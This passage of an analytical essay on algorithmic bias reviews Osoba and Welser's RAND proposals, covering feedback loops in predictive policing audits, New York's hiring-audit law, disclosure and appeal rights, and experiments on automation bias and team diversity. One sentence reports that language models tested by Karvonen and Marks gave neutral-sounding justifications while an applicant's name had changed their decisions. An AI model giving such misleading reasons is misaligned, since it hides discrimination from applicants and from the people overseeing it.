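Suppose that two districts each have 100 crimes a month, and the police send 60 per cent of their patrols to district A and 40 per cent to district B. If the police detect crimes in proportion to patrols, they might record 60 in A and 40 in B. The auditor sees that A has 60 per cent of recorded crime and 60 per cent of patrols, and concludes that the patrols are exactly proportional. The same would happen if the police sent 90 per cent of patrols to A. If $p$ is A's share of patrols and $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the true numbers of crimes, then

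$$\text{A's share of recorded crime} = \frac{p\,C_A}{p\,C_A + (1-p)\,C_B}$$

This equals $p$ whenever the districts have the same amount of crime. The auditor is then comparing the patrol share with itself, so the police pass however they divide their patrols.

If the police then base each month's patrols on the previous month's records, a small real difference in crime between the districts produces a growing difference in patrols. Each month multiplies the ratio of patrols in A to patrols in B by $C_A/C_B$. If A has 10 per cent more crime than B and patrols start out equal, A receives 87 per cent of the patrols after 20 months. Osoba and Welser's program must have shifted attention more sharply than this, because its two groups diverged even though their crime rates were equal.

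Real records are less extreme because the public reports many crimes regardless of where the police patrol. The problem is worst for offences that the police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession. Auditors need evidence that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey asking residents about crimes they have suffered. The impact ratio avoids the problem in hiring because it uses only the selections and each applicant's group. False positive rates are still affected if the recorded outcome is an arrest.

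Two years after the first report, Osoba returned to criminal justice in *Algorithmic equity*, with a different team that included Boudreaux. They drew on philosophy, law and technical research to develop a method for examining algorithmic decisions, and applied it to car insurance, recruitment and criminal justice. Their work included a detailed audit of an algorithm in part of North Carolina's criminal justice system. They also recommended practical mechanisms for governing algorithms, of which Osoba and Welser had offered few in 2017.

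### Regulatory restraint and the question of size

Welser thought it too early for a general testing requirement. He raised with Herold the question of whether a developer should test a product once 300 children use it or only at 100,000, which statistics can partly answer. Suppose a program decides which pupils enter an advanced course, and 10 per cent of its users belong to a minority. It admits half of the majority pupils and 40 per cent of the minority, an impact ratio of 0.8. With 300 users, 30 of them from the minority, $z$ is about 1.0, so the tester can't distinguish the gap from chance. The gap would have to reach about 19 percentage points to be detectable, compared with about one point with 100,000 users.

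A developer could pool results from many schools to get a larger sample, but this might hide a problem at a few of them. Regulators have to choose between the risks of small samples and pooled ones, and decide how much harm to a small number of children justifies the cost of testing. Welser was right that the industry had not worked this out, but that is also a reason for a regulator to set a threshold.

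In a 2018 TechCrunch article that RAND republished, Osoba called for human oversight and appeals, and wrote that top-down government regulation might not be a feasible or desirable fix for algorithmic bias. Yet he cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which is itself top-down regulation, as establishing a right to challenge automated decisions. His objection makes more sense if he objected less to governments requiring fair procedures than to their dictating fair results.

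Sandvig and colleagues had already suggested a kind of regulation that fits this position, which they called "regulation toward auditability". Legislators would make it easier to find out how platforms behave, rather than telling them how to behave. They would add an exception to the hacking law for audits in the public interest and fund a body to carry out audits routinely. Osoba and Welser adopted the audits but not the legal programme, even though it would have eased the tension between their support for audits and their plea for restraint. Even with that programme, society would still have to argue about values and decide which results are acceptable because, as Sandvig and colleagues noted, auditors of algorithms lack the agreed standards that financial auditors have.

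### New York City's audit requirement

Under New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates beforehand that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

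In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. If an employer has published no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it has broken the law, has no such tool or has decided that its tool is exempt.

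The city's enforcement did not make up for this. In an audit released in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the city had reviewed. City officials had found one possible violation, and the Comptroller's staff found 17.

The audits may also miss discrimination. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance appears to let an auditor merge a supplier's data from several employers without separating it by position. A company like pymetrics could then report a reassuring average while some of its models put black applicants at a serious disadvantage. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that auditors measure each position separately, as federal guidelines already expect individual employers to do.

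New York's experience partly supports Welser's caution about general mandates. But it is weak evidence against a requirement with a clear scope and active enforcement, because the city let employers decide whether the law applied to them and missed most of the possible violations.

### The law in December 2026

President Trump ordered US federal agencies in 2025 to reduce their enforcement of disparate impact, and a federal memo in June 2026 also opposed enforcing it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also plans to withdraw its interpretive guidelines. But the doctrine remains part of employment law because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so job applicants can still sue.

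*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether job applicants can sue the company that supplies the screening software. Derek Mobley, who is black, over 40 and has a disability, alleges that Workday's tools helped to reject him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed his age-discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. If the agency theory succeeds, suppliers will have a strong reason to audit their own models, even if regulators don't require it.

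Colorado passed a broad law on discrimination by AI systems in 2024, postponed it in 2025, and returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 26-189.

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, which places extra duties on suppliers and employers. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them until December 2027 for hiring systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

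## Informing the public and diversifying development teams

Osoba and Welser's less technical remedies depend on the people affected by a system, the officials who use it and the engineers who build it, whereas an auditor needs access to a large number of decisions.

### Telling people that an algorithm took part

Osoba and Welser preferred disclosure to full explanation mainly because disclosure is feasible. An organisation knows whether it used software to make a decision, even if nobody there can explain how the software reached its answer. They also thought users already expected such openness, and pointed to the backlash over how Facebook chose what to show people.

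An organization can give people the reasons for a particular decision, which tells them more than a bare notice that an algorithm was used but doesn't require a full account of how it works. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, and they can do so without publishing their scoring formulas. Suppose a landlord's screening program rejects a renter because it matched her to someone else's eviction record. If the landlord tells her that the reason was an eviction in 2019, she can show that it wasn't hers, which she couldn't do if he told her only that he uses software.

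The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American civil-rights coalition, asks for both kinds of information in *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap*, a set of recommendations issued in June 2026. Landlords would have to say in advance, in plain language, when automated tools influence screening, rents, fees, renewals or evictions. They would also have to publish their criteria before anyone pays an application fee, so that people with no chance of qualifying don't pay it. After a refusal, they would have to name the main factors and types of data behind it, and citing a score would not be enough.

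The coalition wants written reasons for every refusal, whether or not the landlord used software. This would close a gap like the one in New York's Local Law 144, which lets employers decide whether their tools require a notice.

The reasons a system gives for a decision are more useful for correcting factual mistakes than for detecting discrimination. The language models that Karvonen and Marks tested gave neutral-sounding justifications even when changing the applicant's name had changed the decision. A rejected applicant also can't see how the system treated other applicants, so finding a disparate impact still requires an audit.

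### Contesting the decision

Telling people that an algorithm has counted against them does little on its own to help them. In the 2018 article that RAND republished, Osoba called for appeals to a human because people whom a system had misidentified, at an airport or in an employment database, could not find out where their photograph was, whether anyone had sold it, or whether an error had harmed them.

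The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wants appeals to go to a reviewer with authority to override the software, because an appeal does little good if the reviewer can't change the result. It also wants the process to be fast enough to matter in a competitive rental market, and would forbid landlords to refuse anyone solely because of a screening score. One person it interviewed had applied for a home in New Orleans through the property site Zillow and was rejected. That renter was lucky that the landlord then got in touch, unprompted, and offered to "give this a try".

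Even a good appeals process helps only the people who use it. If a program wrongly rejects 100 qualified renters, 20 of them appeal and the reviewer corrects half of those cases, 90 remain wrongly rejected. To help some of the people whom appeals miss, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights suggests that developers run public channels for reporting errors, put confirmed corrections into their data and later versions, and publish regular summaries of what they found and fixed. If ten successful appeals reveal that a program confuses people with similar names, the developer can correct the fault for everyone. The coalition also wants developers to design hiring tools that send close or high-stakes cases to a human without the applicant having to complain first.

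Human review works only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias can undermine this remedy too, because a reviewer who routinely accepts the software's output adds delay but no protection.

### Teaching people to question the output

Osoba and Welser had only anecdotes to support their hope that informed scepticism would weaken automation bias. Users of dating sites routinely question their matches, and journalism about the 2008 financial crash made people warier of complex models. The public also objected to SketchFactor, an app that combined users' reports into a score for how "sketchy" a neighbourhood was. Critics saw that the score would probably encode existing prejudices about places.

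Scepticism is relatively easy in these cases. Someone who has been on a bad date has direct evidence that the match was poor, and SketchFactor's critics could object to the idea without checking any scores. A caseworker looking at a stranger's risk score has neither advantage. The anecdotes also omit the risk that sceptical people will reject good advice along with the bad.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, measured both effects. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then decided whether to accept ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles. Half the answers were wrong. The first two rows below give the results.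 The last two show, calculated from those results, how often students would make the right choice, by accepting correct advice or rejecting incorrect advice, if the AI were right 50 or 90 per cent of the time.

| | Brief introduction | Literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected correct advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Right choices if half the advice is correct | 62.5% | 57.2% |
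| Right choices if 90% of the advice is correct | 77.2% | 62.0% |

The fall in over-reliance was small enough to be due to chance, but the rise in rejections of correct advice was statistically significant and fairly large, at 0.78 standard deviations. On these figures, the text would improve students' choices only if more than about 71 per cent of the AI's advice were wrong. The last row assumes that students would behave the same way with a more accurate system, and 36 people is a very small sample. But in general, the better the system, the more indiscriminate doubt worsens users' decisions.

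Telling people to be sceptical did no better in Peters and Scharlau's *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025). Their 61 laboratory and 70 online participants sorted either abstract shapes or pictures that might be real or AI-generated, with advice that became much less accurate for part of the experiment. Half the conditions included an instruction to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. Participants who received it performed worse than those who received neutral information. In *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from his research centre, TRR 318, Peters said the instruction had hardly changed how people used the advice.

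Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), which is also closer to Osoba and Welser's subject because the simulated AI was biased. In three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people, participants diagnosed an imaginary disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. The AI systematically made the same type of mistake. After 60 samples, Vicente and Matute had participants classify another 25 without the AI to see whether they had picked up its bias.

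In the first experiment, some participants learned that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time and others that it was right 80 per cent of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but participants who heard about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and acquired less of the bias. A general warning about AI errors and bias also reduced the bias they acquired. In the third experiment, however, people with a warning and AI support still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

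These results may differ because only some participants could check the advice. Vicente and Matute's participants could see which colour was more common, so a warning gave them a reason to look. Somebody who can't tell a real face from a generated one gains little from a reminder that the AI may be wrong. People can also check advice against their knowledge of the subject. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on teaching decisions. When the AI offered a wrong label, tutors gave a wrong answer 66 per cent of the time and lay participants 76 per cent. When the AI offered only written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

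Practice seems more promising than a text or a warning. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Some attended a two-hour workshop where they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer from a language model, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Clerc and colleagues had supplied a prompt for each problem and left important information out of half the prompts.

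Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of these poor prompts, while the others accepted 66.7 per cent. When workshop pupils accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the others. The gain in their final answers was much smaller, with an average of 11.4 points out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the others.

The school assigned pupils by class, so the groups may have differed beforehand, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The test also used incomplete answers, which are easier to recognise than an unfair pattern across many decisions. Still, the workshop changed what pupils did. Their ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes had almost no relation to their scores, so those ratings would not have revealed the change. People who know more about AI may even judge themselves less accurately. Neuroscience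 News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which AI-literate users of ChatGPT overestimated their performance more than novices did.

### Training officials and professionals

Officials have power over other people, so they can do more harm by trusting a system too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who will soon hold such power. The cadets identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

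In a study by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. The cadets were no more likely to use correct advice, although the measure could not separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The result looks encouraging for AI education, which West Point provides, but the researchers did not assign anyone to that education, and they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In the combined data, knowledge of and experience with AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Military training, the academy's selection of students or the three-year gap could each explain some of the difference.

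A trial with doctors gives more reason for concern. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

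If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Some of that gap may reflect the help that doctors got from correct advice rather than automation bias, and the trial had no group working without AI to separate the two. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. But doctors were still vulnerable to bad advice after 20 hours of training, and a reviewer in a welfare office is unlikely to get that much.

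The European Union's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In its proposal for the amendments that took effect in July 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on governments and itself to encourage training in AI literacy. Both versions concern the people who operate a system, whereas Osoba and Welser had hoped to educate the applicants and defendants it is used to judge.

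Educating those people also raises a question of fairness. The Brookings Institution's 2019 paper *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation* called widespread algorithmic literacy crucial. It went further than Osoba and Welser by calling for everyone subject to automated decisions to learn how the systems work, and it suggested that public agencies help teach them. But it also said that people deserve to know when bias has harmed them and how to respond. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned lenders against offering financial education in place of the right to have a decision explained and to challenge it, because this can shift the blame for unfair systems onto individuals. The experiments support that warning, since even people with training miss errors. A rejected borrower who spots an error still needs somebody with the power to correct it.

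### Changing who builds the system

Osoba and Welser claim that diverse teams may notice disparate impact sooner. This is easily confused with the stronger claim that women and members of minorities write less biased models, but the evidence for the two claims is quite different.

Some well-known discoveries support the modest claim. Joy Buolamwini, a black researcher at MIT, found the facial-recognition errors that Osoba cited in 2018, and IBM and Microsoft then promised improvements, as Brookings recounts. Latanya Sweeney, a black computer scientist at Harvard, found that searches for names associated with African-Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements for arrest records. Both women worked outside the companies concerned, so their discoveries also support independent testing. However, a few successes can't show how often diverse teams overlook a problem.

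Bo Cowgill and colleagues tested the stronger claim in a field experiment, *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020). They had about 400 engineers each build a program to predict people's math performance, and randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives, and awareness and technical knowledge of bias. They then examined 8.2 million predictions about some 20,000 people whose real scores they knew.

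Cowgill and colleagues found that biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. They found no evidence that female engineers, minority engineers or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which Brookings describes, fits this result. The company had trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and it marked down any résumé that contained the word "women's". A team of women who used the same data in the same way would probably have built a tool with the same bias.

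The experiment did find one advantage in diversity. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy. If two models have errors of the same typical size $\sigma$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those errors, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If two engineers' models each have a typical error of 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the models reduces the error only to 9.7. With a correlation of 0.3, it falls to 8.1, even though neither engineer is any better. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that both models share. If each underestimates women's scores by 5 points, so does the average. Biased data tends to give every engineer's model the same bias. A company would also have to pay people to build separate models, whereas most teams build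 one together. The experiment predates AI coding assistants, which may make engineers' errors more alike.

The same reasoning applies to spotting problems, even with only one model. If five reviewers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing a particular harm, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will notice it. If they all have the same blind spots, the chance is still only 20 per cent. Recruiting people of different races and sexes helps to the extent that it gives a team different blind spots, and recruiting from different professions may help in the same way.

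Brookings addressed engineers' inexperience with social policy more directly than Osoba and Welser did. It advised companies to bring engineers together with staff from legal, marketing, strategy and communications departments when a system could do real harm. A lawyer might notice, for example, that setting a different pass mark for each race invites a discrimination claim. Brookings drew on discussions with 40 experts for this advice and did not test such teams.

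Attitudes may also matter when a company chooses people to check a system's output. In an experiment described in *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse-gas emissions. Their attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographic characteristics did, and sceptics caught errors more reliably. The sceptics already held these attitudes before the experiment, so the result doesn't show that a course could produce them. Checking a number against a table is also much easier than recognising that a system is unfair.
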